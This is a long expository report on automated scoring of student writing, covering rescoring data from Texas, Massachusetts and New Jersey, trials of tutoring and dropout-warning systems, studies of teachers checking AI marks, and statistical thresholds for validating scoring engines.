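Schools can often ask for a person to reread a student's exam answer if they think the state has marked it too harshly. These requests, and the faults that teachers and officials have found in live exams, give some idea of how scoring engines perform outside a study. The figures are easy to misread, though, because schools challenge only scores they think are too low.

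### The Texas engine

Cambium Assessment and Pearson score the written answers in Texas, using Cambium's engine. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical study of the reading exams, describes how the engine works. The engine measures features of an answer's meaning and of its writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety. For each part of an essay's mark, it adds the predictions of two models, one for the mark a first human scorer would give and one for the mark a second scorer would give.

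Suppose the first model gives Ana's essay a 20% chance of a 0 for language conventions, a 50% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 2. The second model's figures are 10%, 60% and 30%. The engine multiplies these chances to find the probability of each total from 0 to 4. Ana gets a 2 because it is the most likely total, but the engine's estimates give it only a 39% chance of being right and a 61% chance of being wrong.

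The study calls one of the two models "classical" and does not name the other's type. Cambium Assessment said in 2022 that it had been using neural networks, including transformers, the design behind large language models. The second model may well be a neural network, but the company was describing its work in general. State officials insist that the engine is not AI like ChatGPT, but it could still be a neural network, because many neural networks score text without generating any. Walter Stroup, an education professor, told The Austin Chronicle that the engine is machine learning, since developers train it on marked essays and then have it rate new ones.

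Officials also say that the engine does not learn from one answer to the next, which is true while it is scoring. But a few days after testing ended in April 2024, Cambium retrained it on answers from the live exam and then rescored everything. For the English II essay, Cambium had only about 2,500 newly marked essays to retrain the engine and test the result.

Cambium, which built the engine, also measured its accuracy, and the agency and its technical advisers oversaw the work. People scored a random tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's marks. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87% of the time, while two people matched each other 85% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because experts had settled some of the disagreements before the human scores became final. When marking essays for ideas on a scale from 0 to 6, the engine gave the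 same mark as people in 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the grade, and was two or more points out in 7% to 13%.

### The dispute over zeros

Complaints began with the first exam the engine scored, in December 2023, when more written answers across the state got zero. According to The Texas Tribune, the agency explained the increase by saying that most students who sit the December exam are retaking it after a low score, and that the marking rules had changed. In December 2022 only a blank answer got zero, but under the new rules an answer with no coherent structure or evidence could get zero too.

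The first explanation is weak, because in every year most December candidates are retaking the exam. It also does not fit the Lewisville district, where some students first sit the exam in December and the superintendent reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. In March 2024 the agency offered districts appointments to read their students' zero-scored essays. According to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), staff would not discuss the scoring or take rescoring requests at these appointments.

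The argument grew after the spring exams. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said that 45% to 50% of students, depending on grade level, had scored zero, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*. The agency again cited the marking rules, which give even a well-written essay zero if it is off topic. But Texas introduced the redesigned test in 2023, so the new rules better explain a rise in zeros from 2022 to 2023 than one from 2023 to 2024.

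Better evidence comes from the spring 2024 essays that the engine and people scored separately. The table's second and third columns give the share of these essays that scored zero for ideas. The last column gives the share of all essays that got zero under fixed rules, without a person reading them.

| Essay | Zeros from people | Zeros from the engine | Zeros under fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
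| Grade 3 | 27% | 26% | 16% |
| Grade 4 | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Grade 5 | 47% | 38% | 7% |
| Grade 6 | 33% | 27% | 8% |
| Grade 7 | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| Grade 8 | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| English I | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| English II | 23% | 21% | 9% |

People gave more zeros than the engine on all eight essays, so the engine's judgement probably did not raise the number of zeros that spring. The effect of the fixed rules is harder to assess. They mostly caught essays of eight words or fewer and essays in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage or the question. A person would surely have given zero to nearly all the very short essays, but might have given a point or two to an essay built around long quotations. The study covers only the spring exams, so it does not establish what happened in December.

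### Three years of rescoring requests

Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore written answers on the spring reading exams rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks requests rose because superintendents talked to one another and the press kept covering the issue.

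The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with a report in The Dallas Morning News that Dallas alone asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers that year. Each reading test has three written answers, so the state may have counted tests while Dallas counted answers, or Dallas may have included other subjects. The growth since 2024 is therefore uncertain, but requests about tripled between 2025 and 2026.

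In 2026 the reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of requests. The agency prefers to cite the share of all written answers on the reading exams that changed, which was below 0.5%, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). More than 3.2 million students took the exams, but schools requested reviews of only about 2% of tests, so neither figure measures accuracy.

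### Why 21% is not an error rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, a second reader would give the same mark to 600, a higher mark to 200 and a lower mark to 200, so the first marks are neither harsh nor generous on average. If a district submitted all 1,000 for review, 20% would go up and none would go down, because Texas never lowers a score after a review. A district whose teachers were good at spotting harsh marks might submit only 300 of the essays, including 150 of the 200 that deserved more, and 50% would go up even though the quality of the marking was the same.

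The 2024 study gives a rough idea of what would happen if Texas districts chose essays at random. On the English II essay, the engine's mark for ideas differed from the human mark half the time. The engine was slightly more generous on average, so a person would have given a higher mark to roughly a fifth of the essays and a lower mark to about three in ten. Ordinary disagreement between readers could therefore produce a success rate of about 21% without any fault in the engine. Requests about short answers would lower the expected rate, because readers agree on those more often, while careful selection would raise it.

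The rate also leaves out many errors. Some schools never challenged harsh marks, perhaps because of the $50 fee for an unsuccessful request, and no school has a reason to challenge generous ones.

Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up in 2026, and people 42%. In 2024 people decided 28% of scores on the reading exams. If that share was similar in 2026, human scores were about one and a half times as common among the raised scores as among all scores. The engine passes many of the harder answers to people, so this does not show that people mark worse than the engine. On short answers for which the engine had low confidence, two people gave the same mark 79% of the time in 2024, compared with 85% on a random sample. For a fair comparison, the state would need to report how many of the 64,489 requests concerned each kind of score, and compare answers of similar difficulty.

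Some results from 2025 are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests that year and 35% received higher scores, which is unsurprising because the district chose which tests to submit. But scores rose on 85% of its roughly 450 third-grade tests, and on nearly 40% they rose by four or more points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted also received higher scores. In Alpine, a small district, scores rose on 37% of 79 tests. When its superintendent complained, an agency official replied that such changes reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". That is a reasonable answer to Alpine, but it does not explain the third-grade results.

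In the 2024 study, the engine and human scorers differed by two or more points on either part of the mark for only about 7% of third-grade essays. Jumps as large as those in 2025 suggest a particular fault, perhaps in that year's question, in the models trained for it or in the fixed rules, which in 2024 gave more zeros in third grade than in any other. Districts may also have been very good at choosing which tests to submit. The agency could find out by having people reread a random sample of third-grade essays from 2025, including some that no school had challenged.

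Even if most of the changes come from ordinary disagreement, they can affect a school's rating. Arlington, another Texas district, sent tests back after the 2025 ratings came out. The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 campuses received higher scores in December, and that some schools' ratings rose from an F to a D.

### The state's defence

The agency defends the engine on cost and speed. Since the 2022–23 school year, Texas law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on a test, so the exams now require many more written answers. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), there were about 15.8 million of these in 2024, and the law requires the state to report results within 21 days. The agency estimates that scoring them all by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million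 to $20 million a year, or a little over $1 per written answer.

The saving so far appears to be smaller. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. It had earlier told The Texas Tribune that the number of scorers would fall from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, so it was probably counting different things in the two cases. Rescoring would also have cost districts about $2.6 million in 2026 if the state charged $50 for each of the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests.

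Speed is a stronger argument for machine grading than accuracy, because late results would affect every student who needs to know whether to retake an exam, while scoring errors affect a minority. But correcting a wrong score can also take weeks.

The appeal court's ruling is limited evidence for the engine, because the court decided that the districts had not proved their case and did not test the engine itself. Five districts sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings, 28 more joined them, and a lower court blocked the ratings. The appeal court overturned that decision in July 2025. The state had called several experts, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that the engine does better than a second human scorer would. The districts called no testing experts and offered school administrators' doubts about results such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science,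 which school closures during the pandemic could also have caused.

### A correction that did not involve the engine

In September 2026, Texas rescored short typed entries that the engine had not marked, so the correction provides no evidence about the engine. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that the correction came from an annual review, in which content experts raised scores on about 1.7% of the exams they checked. It helped about 27,200 students, roughly twice the number of scores raised through rescoring requests that year. Such a review has the advantage of not depending on complaints.

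### Massachusetts: a zero that should have been a six

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared some students' essays with their preliminary scores on the state exam, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and found three scores that looked wrong. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, told Boston.com that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she thought it deserved six.

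The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, had the wrong score. Cognia had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was resolved by early August, before families usually get their full reports. State officials said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

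The state blamed "a temporary technical issue". The scoring model could have been at fault, but it could equally be that some essays reached the engine incomplete or that their scores were lost or misdirected afterwards. Officials described the engine as AI that scores essays using examples marked by people, which could describe a neural network or an older method.

People also score 10% of MCAS essays, as a check on the engine. If those essays were a random sample, the 75,000 that people read would have included about 140 of the faulty scores. Texas found gaps of two or more points on roughly a tenth of essays in ordinary scoring. At that rate, the Massachusetts sample would have contained about 7,500 such gaps, and 140 more would hardly have changed the average agreement. This may be why the check missed the fault. Another possibility is that people read their share before the fault began.

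Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check only 10% of essays may not be enough. If people had checked 20%, they would have seen about 280 of the faulty scores, but those would still have made up only 0.19% of the essays checked. Investigating every very large gap between the engine's score and a person's would probably help more, since the two should rarely differ by six points out of seven. The teacher found the fault this way, by looking at individual essays, which she could do because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems before the scores become final.

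### New Jersey's plan

New Jersey hired Cambium under a two-year, $58.7 million contract for the tests it introduced in spring 2026. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, Cambium's engine would score essays and short answers in grades 3 to 10 and on the high school exit exam. Another company, Measurement Incorporated, would supply and train people to score about a quarter of the answers by hand. A state spokesperson said that Cambium does not use generative AI, which again leaves open whether the engine includes a neural network.

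From about 2016, New Jersey had both a person and a machine score each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. By 2025 a machine alone scored most essays, and the state's 2026 plan only partly reverses that change.

New Jersey planned to train the engine on human-scored practice tests that students took in October and November. Students may write more carefully in the real exit exam in March, and they will have had several more months of teaching. Texas retrains its engine on answers from the actual exam so that it reflects how students write under those conditions. New Jersey would need to do the same, or at least compare the engine's scores with human scores on the March answers.

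Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reread the writing of every student who fails. His proposal would protect students better than the Texas system, because they would not need a school to notice the problem or risk a fee. But if a second reading could only raise a score, some students would pass because their second reader was generous.

In 2024, New Hampshire temporarily returned its elementary and middle school essays to human scorers, after Cambium's engine had scored most of them for at least five years (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). A change in average scores after the switch would not show which method was more accurate, because the students and questions would also have changed. To compare the two methods, the state would need to run the engine on the essays that people had scored.

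### England's grades without exams

In England in 2020, an algorithm helped decide students' exam grades without marking any of their work. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then used each school's past results to adjust the grades and keep the national pattern of grades close to that of 2019. Richardson and Clesham (2021), in *Rise of the machines?*, stress that the model used no AI, so it was not a neural network.

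Suppose the model predicted that a school's ten history students would get two As, five Bs and three Cs. The two students their teachers had ranked highest got the As. The third-ranked student got a B even if she was just as good, and better work from her could not have added a third A. Her grade could be wrong even if the school's overall results were right. A scoring engine at least bases its mark on the student's own answer.

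The adjustment lowered 39% of the grades that teachers had predicted. This is not an error rate, because teachers' predictions were generous overall and the model had to lower many of them to match the results of 2019. Some of the lowered grades were probably close to what the students would have earned in an exam, but without exams nobody could tell which. After national protests, the government let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

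## Trials and surveys of use by students and teachers

Schools use prediction software hoping that students will do better when someone acts on its output, and they rely on staff to notice when the output is wrong. High accuracy in testing does not guarantee that either will happen, but several trials and experiments have examined both directly.

### Cognitive Tutor Algebra

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is an American course that combines classroom teaching with practice software. The software uses Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) to decide when a student has mastered a skill. John Pane and colleagues tested the course in a trial that chose at random which schools would use it. K-12 Dive reported a sample of 18,000 students in 147 middle and high schools across seven states.

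In the first year, final test scores did not differ significantly between schools with and without the course, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. In the second year, high school students who took the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because fewer students took part.

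The trial is good evidence for the course as a whole. The What Works Clearinghouse's government review, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), covered 5,738 of the high school students and found that the study met the clearinghouse's standards without reservations. But the trial does not show how much the learner model contributed. Teachers who used the course also reported more group work, and RAND, the research organisation that ran the study, could not tell whether the software or the rest of the programme had caused the gain.

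The software's logs make it harder to credit the learner model with the gain. Sales and Pane (2018) found that students often moved on from a section without showing mastery, and that this was much more common in the second year, when the course worked better. If the gain came from holding students back until the model judged them ready, this would probably have been less common in the second year. Teachers may have learned when to overrule the software, or they may have improved in other ways that made up for the skipped practice.

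### A chatbot tutor in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, a newer kind of tutor based on a large language model, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Grades were randomly assigned either to spend their remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo or to keep their usual sessions, some of which used other practice software.

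Students assigned to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Separate studies of Khan Academy without the tutor found similar gains per hour of practice, so the tutor may have added little. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

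In a companion experiment with one class, help from an AI tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it.

Neither the algebra trial nor the Khanmigo trial changed only the learner model. To find out whether a neural network teaches better than BKT, researchers could use the same set of exercises and hints for every student, randomly assign each student to one of the two models to choose their next exercise, and compare scores on an outside test. Whole programmes of mathematics software usually raise scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, so changing only the model might add 0.05 at most. To have an 80% chance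 of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 6,300 students in each group, or roughly half as many if an earlier test accounted for half the variation in scores.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted each public middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used combinations of decision trees rather than a neural network, but turning a prediction into help is equally difficult with either. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students to see whether the warnings worked.

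The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the students it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. These figures alone cannot show whether a warning helped anyone, because students labelled high risk were already less likely to graduate.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of the cut-off between labels.

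1. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's predicted chance of graduating. If the result, u, was below 0.785, the student was labelled high risk. A student with a predicted chance of 75.4% was therefore high risk, while one with 75.6% was at moderate risk.
2. Two such students are almost alike apart from the label, so the researchers kept only those within one percentage point of the cut-off, 1,888 students in all.
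3. They fitted the equation Y = α + τH + β(u − 0.785) + γ(u − 0.785)H. Y is 1 for a student who graduated on time and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one.
4. The terms with β and γ allow graduation rates to rise or fall smoothly with the score on each side of the cut-off. Any sudden jump at the cut-off is τ, the estimated effect of the label.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and it compares those labelled high risk with those labelled moderate risk. If schools also helped some moderate-risk students, the estimate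 understates the benefit of a warning over no warning.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state left schools to decide how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. A weak result could therefore mean that the help did not work or that many students never got any. Other warning systems have also had disappointing results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence in its first year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

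### Whether individual scores were needed

Perdomo and colleagues also trained a model that used only facts about a student's school and district, such as average test scores and local income. Among the 11% of students this model ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time. When the model also used each student's own record, the figure was 61%. They argue that this difference hardly matters, because both groups have plenty of room to improve. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If help raises each of these students' chance of graduating by five percentage points, about 360 more will graduate, whichever model the state uses.

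That argument depends on help working equally well for everyone who receives it. By the same figures, the model with individual records would find about 500 more students per grade who were not going to graduate on time. If help instead enabled one in eight of the students found who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, and had no effect on the others, the individual model would lead to about 350 extra graduates and the school-level model to about 290. The Wisconsin data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

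Targeting whole schools also avoids the need for personal data and allows for remedies such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. But targeting schools can overlook a struggling student in a successful district.

The individual scores also raised a fairness problem. They understated nearly all students' chances of graduating, but White students' chances by more. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35% and others about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached White students before equally at-risk students from other groups.

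### Whether teachers catch a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used deliberately wrong marks to test how well teachers check marking. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work marked five out of ten. The work deserved an eight in one version and a two in the other, and a checklist showed which parts of the answer were right, according to PsyPost. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The teachers then set their own marks.

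Monash University's *AI blind spot* found that teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought it came from AI, which left a 22% larger gap in fairness. The figure is relative, so if teachers ended up one point short of the right mark when they believed a colleague had set it, they would end up 1.22 points short when they believed AI had. They corrected a generous mark about equally often in both cases. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

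The experiment isolates the effect of the AI label but does not measure how far any suggested mark moves a teacher from the mark they would have chosen alone. Its checklist also made the error easier to spot than it would be in an ordinary essay. Overly harsh marks may therefore go uncorrected more often in practice, particularly when a teacher has a large pile to mark.

The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a trial in a large economics course at the university. Teaching assistants reviewed AI suggestions on whether students' essays met each point of a marking guide, accepting 88% and correcting 12%. No errors were planted among the suggestions, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The 354 students were randomly assigned to get feedback prepared with the AI or feedback from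 people alone. Revised essays were better in the AI group, by about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 70th. This result doesn't show whether those students also wrote a better next essay.

### Whether explanations help

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of judging whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Each judged 20 responses without AI and 20 under each of four AI conditions. The researchers chose the responses so that the AI's verdict was right on 16 of every 20. In the table, "others" are the people recruited online.

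| What people saw | Correct overall (tutors, others) | Wrong when the AI was wrong (tutors, others) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70%, 71% | 52%, 54% |
| The AI's verdict | 70%, 74% | 66%, 76% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 73%, 75% | 75%, 80% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 71%, 76% | 65%, 79% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 73%, 77% | 72%, 84% |

On the four cases the AI got wrong, people were also wrong about half the time when they didn't see its verdict, so these were hard cases. When they saw the verdict, they were wrong about 70% of the time. Adding written reasons raised this error rate further, while highlighting had no significant effect on it. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both nearly doubled the time people took per response, from about six seconds to 11 or 12.

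The averages imply that written reasons made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. People's accuracy rose from about 83% to 86% on cases the AI got right and fell from about 29% to 23% on cases it got wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was usually right, but with a less reliable AI the same explanations could have done more harm than good. The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the others did, but they also rejected more of its correct ones and ended up slightly less accurate. Someone who accepted every verdict would have got 80% right, more than either group averaged under any condition.

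The participants were judging praise rather than marking pupils' work, and the AI was always right on the first five responses, which may have made them too trusting. A study of marking, summarised by the company Claire Labs in *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, found that written explanations improved educators' feedback but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their marks. The AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* describes an experiment that compares teachers who see no AI mark, a suggested mark, or a suggested mark with a short explanation. That design could separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the explanation.

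### What test-takers and teachers accept

Many people are content with machine marking. In *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues surveyed people who had taken PTE Academic, a computer-scored English test that universities and immigration authorities use. They partnered with Pearson, which owns the test, and recruited partly through its forums and contact lists. They collected 486 usable responses between October 2021 and November 2022, and also interviewed 21 people. About 83% of respondents believed the test was fair, and 81% knew that AI produced the final score. When respondents described the AI in their own words, 12% praised it as innovative or similar, 7% called the technology fundamentally flawed and about 4% expected bias.

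The 83% figure is a judgement on the whole test, including its questions and the test centre, so it does not measure approval of the scoring engine alone. It is also weak evidence of accuracy, because candidates never see the score their answers deserved. Several interviewees had mistaken or unproven ideas about how the scoring worked. One had heard that it was better to sing a song than to stay silent, another had practised speaking "more like a robot", and a third wondered whether speech therapy would help her sound British. Leaton Gray and Popov, two of the researchers, also used PTE Academic as a case study in *Power structures and perceptions of AI fairness in high-stakes language testing* (2025).

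Surveys that ask about worries get more negative results. In Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Public concerns over AI English tests*, 39% of the British public said they were concerned that using AI in English tests would increase the risk of cheating. The same share worried that such tests would fail to measure the right skills, and 26% mentioned less human contact. The publisher runs its own English tests, some with human examiners. A question about worries also cannot show how many people would accept an AI-scored test anyway.

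Students often distrust AI marks, according to studies from South Africa and South Korea that Copeland (2026) cites in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. The University of Cambridge reports that staff and students in the Cambridge-led essay study described human marking as part of the "social contract" of university life. Teachers' views depend on what they use the software for. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot with volunteer teachers around Puget Sound, in Washington State, who valued the AI's written comments even when they doubted its scores.

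Students' trust or distrust of an automatic marker is a poor guide to its accuracy. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes earlier research in which students wrongly believed that an automatic marker only looked for keywords, or that its developers had used no real student work. It also cites a study of a language model that marked mathematical proofs about as accurately as people did. Students with access to the model wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it.

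Candidates' beliefs about computer marking can still affect what their scores mean. A PTE candidate who memorises stock sentences and speaks in a monotone because she thinks the computer will score her higher may produce a recording that is poor evidence of her spoken English, even if the computer gives it exactly the score a human examiner would.

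## Statistical checks and human review of machine scores

Teachers often leave wrong machine marks uncorrected, so an exam agency also needs checks that do not depend on someone noticing an error. Testing organisations have a fairly settled procedure for this. It can reduce errors and estimate how many remain, but people still have to decide how many are acceptable.

### From defining a skill to releasing scores

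McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, describe the procedure that ETS recommends.

1. Test designers define the skill, then write questions and a marking guide to fit it.
2. Raters train on sample answers, pass a qualifying test and mark a collection of real answers. Two people mark some of the answers independently, which shows how consistent the marking is.
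3. Developers train several versions of the engine and choose one. They keep a separate set of answers for testing the chosen version.
4. The agency and its contractor agree on acceptance thresholds. They then test the engine on single questions, on whole-test scores and on each relevant group of students.
5. The agency decides whether people, the engine or both will score the exam, and how to detect answers that the engine cannot handle.
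6. The agency publishes a plain description of the scoring and a technical report, and releases the scores.
7. Staff keep comparing the engine's scores with human scores and with earlier results for as long as the engine is in use.

Step 3 keeps the test answers separate because the best of several versions scores better on the answers used to choose it than it would on new ones. This probably happened with DeepStealth. Setting thresholds before the test prevents anyone from choosing ones the engine has already passed.

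### The validity argument

Passing these tests supports only part of what an agency claims about a score. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument, a chain of claims that leads from a student's answer to a decision about the student, with evidence needed for each claim. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), set out the kinds of evidence that machine scoring needs. The chain for Ana's English II essay might look like this.

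| Claim | Supporting evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The mark reflects the quality of this essay | Agreement with careful raters | The raters and the engine share a bias |
| Ana would get a similar mark on another question | Results across questions and markers | The engine works well only on questions it trained on |
| The mark depends on writing skill | Links with features of good writing, experiments with altered answers | The engine rewards length |
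| The mark reflects how Ana writes outside the exam | Coursework and other tests | Students learn a formula for exam essays |
| The mark is a fair basis for a graduation decision | Rates of wrong decisions, overall and by group | Too many capable students fail |

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. Even near-perfect agreement with raters mainly supports the claim in the first row. Wilkens and colleagues used this framework for the French exam and had evidence in four of its five areas, but no independent measure of the candidates' writing. The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, so agencies have looked for numerical thresholds.

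### The usual thresholds

Most agencies start from thresholds that originated with Williamson, Xi and Breyer. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) restates the first three in the table, and McCaffrey and colleagues give the range for the fourth.

| Check | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between engine and human scores (QWK or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
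| Loss compared with the agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference, all students | Less than 0.15 |
| Standardised mean difference, each group | 0.10 or 0.15 |

The usual argument for 0.70 is that its square is 0.49, so the engine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This doesn't explain why half should be enough. The correlation an engine can reach also depends on how consistent the raters are. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.49, even a perfect engine would correlate at only 0.70 with either of them. The second check is stricter when raters are consistent. If two people's scores correlate at 0.90, the engine's correlation with human scores must be above 0.80.

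None of the four checks covers the pass mark. The Texas Education Agency reported that every question in its spring 2024 reading exams met all of its criteria, yet on some essays the scoring engine and human scorers gave the same mark for ideas only about half the time.

ETS has since moved towards PRMSE, which compares the engine's scores with estimated true scores. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.70, and about 0.95 if the engine's scores are to replace human scores directly. Between those values, they consider how much the case for the test relies on agreement with human raters, how the agency will use the engine's scores and how much harm errors could cause. They base the 0.70 minimum partly on precedent and partly on the reliability that test makers often require of human raters.

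For a well-scaled engine, the new threshold of 0.70 is stricter than the old one when the raters' reliability is above 0.70 and more lenient when it is below. A PRMSE of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation with one rater of 0.70 if the raters' reliability is 0.70, but of 0.79 if their reliability is 0.90.

ETS allows exceptions to its minimum PRMSE of 0.70. In one of its case studies, five essay questions had PRMSEs of 0.28, 0.68, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.82. The evaluators dropped the first question, which also had troublesome wording and a gap of 0.145 for one racial or ethnic group. They called the fourth less than desirable, but had no major concerns about the second and third.

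### Testing the thresholds

Casabianca and colleagues tested how students' final scores change as PRMSE falls. They used data from 11,532 school students who took an English test with 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six written answers. An engine scored one of the written answers almost perfectly, and the researchers added increasing amounts of random error to its scores. They repeated the calculation for a shorter test with 13 multiple-choice questions and three written answers. The table compares the results with those from human scoring, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 60 to 70 points.

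| PRMSE for the one answer | Typical change in final score, full test | Typical change, short test | Students placed at the same level, short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 98.8% |
| 0.88 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 98.6% |
| 0.79 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 97.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 96.7% |
| 0.60 | 7.4 | 16.1 | 95.8% |
| 0.46 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 90.0% |

Casabianca and colleagues conclude that 0.70 might serve as a minimum, but their figures show no sharp shift at that point. On the full test, the typical change had already doubled by 0.79 and hardly grew below 0.70. An engine needs to be more accurate when its score makes up more of the result, so an essay that decides a pass on its own would need a much higher threshold than one answer among 32.

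Two engines with similar PRMSE can also affect students very differently. When the researchers stretched the engine's scores, PRMSE fell to 0.68 and about 150 students changed level on the short test. When they raised all the scores instead, it fell to 0.66 and about 900 students changed level. An agency should therefore run its actual decision process with both machine and human scores and count how many decisions change.

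### What language models add

Language models need some checks that older scoring engines do not. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, notes that a language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Exam agencies also cannot fully specify what text the model learned from. She concludes that agreement with human marks is not enough, and that each qualification needs evidence from its own questions and candidates. Using a machine as the only marker requires stronger evidence than using one to check human markers.

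*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that scores can vary within one model and between models. An agency can measure the variation within a model by having it mark each essay in a set ten times. If an essay passes in six runs and fails in four, its result depends largely on chance, even if the model's average agreement with human markers is excellent.

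In the United States, the Center for Assessment's *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Systems* guides state agencies on using AI at each stage of a test, from defining the skill to reporting results. Rupp's *Artificial intelligence and state assessment contracts* (2026) turns technical guidance into sample contract language. Such language could be more useful than another threshold, because a state that buys scoring from a company may be unable to get the evidence unless its contract requires it.

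### Choosing which answers people re-mark

In the most thorough form of review, a person also marks every answer. McCaffrey and colleagues describe two ways to use the pair of marks. The agency can use the engine's mark only as a check, calling in another person when the two marks are far apart, or it can average them. One ETS programme does both. If the marks differ by more than one point, a second person marks the answer, and the final score is the average of all three marks.

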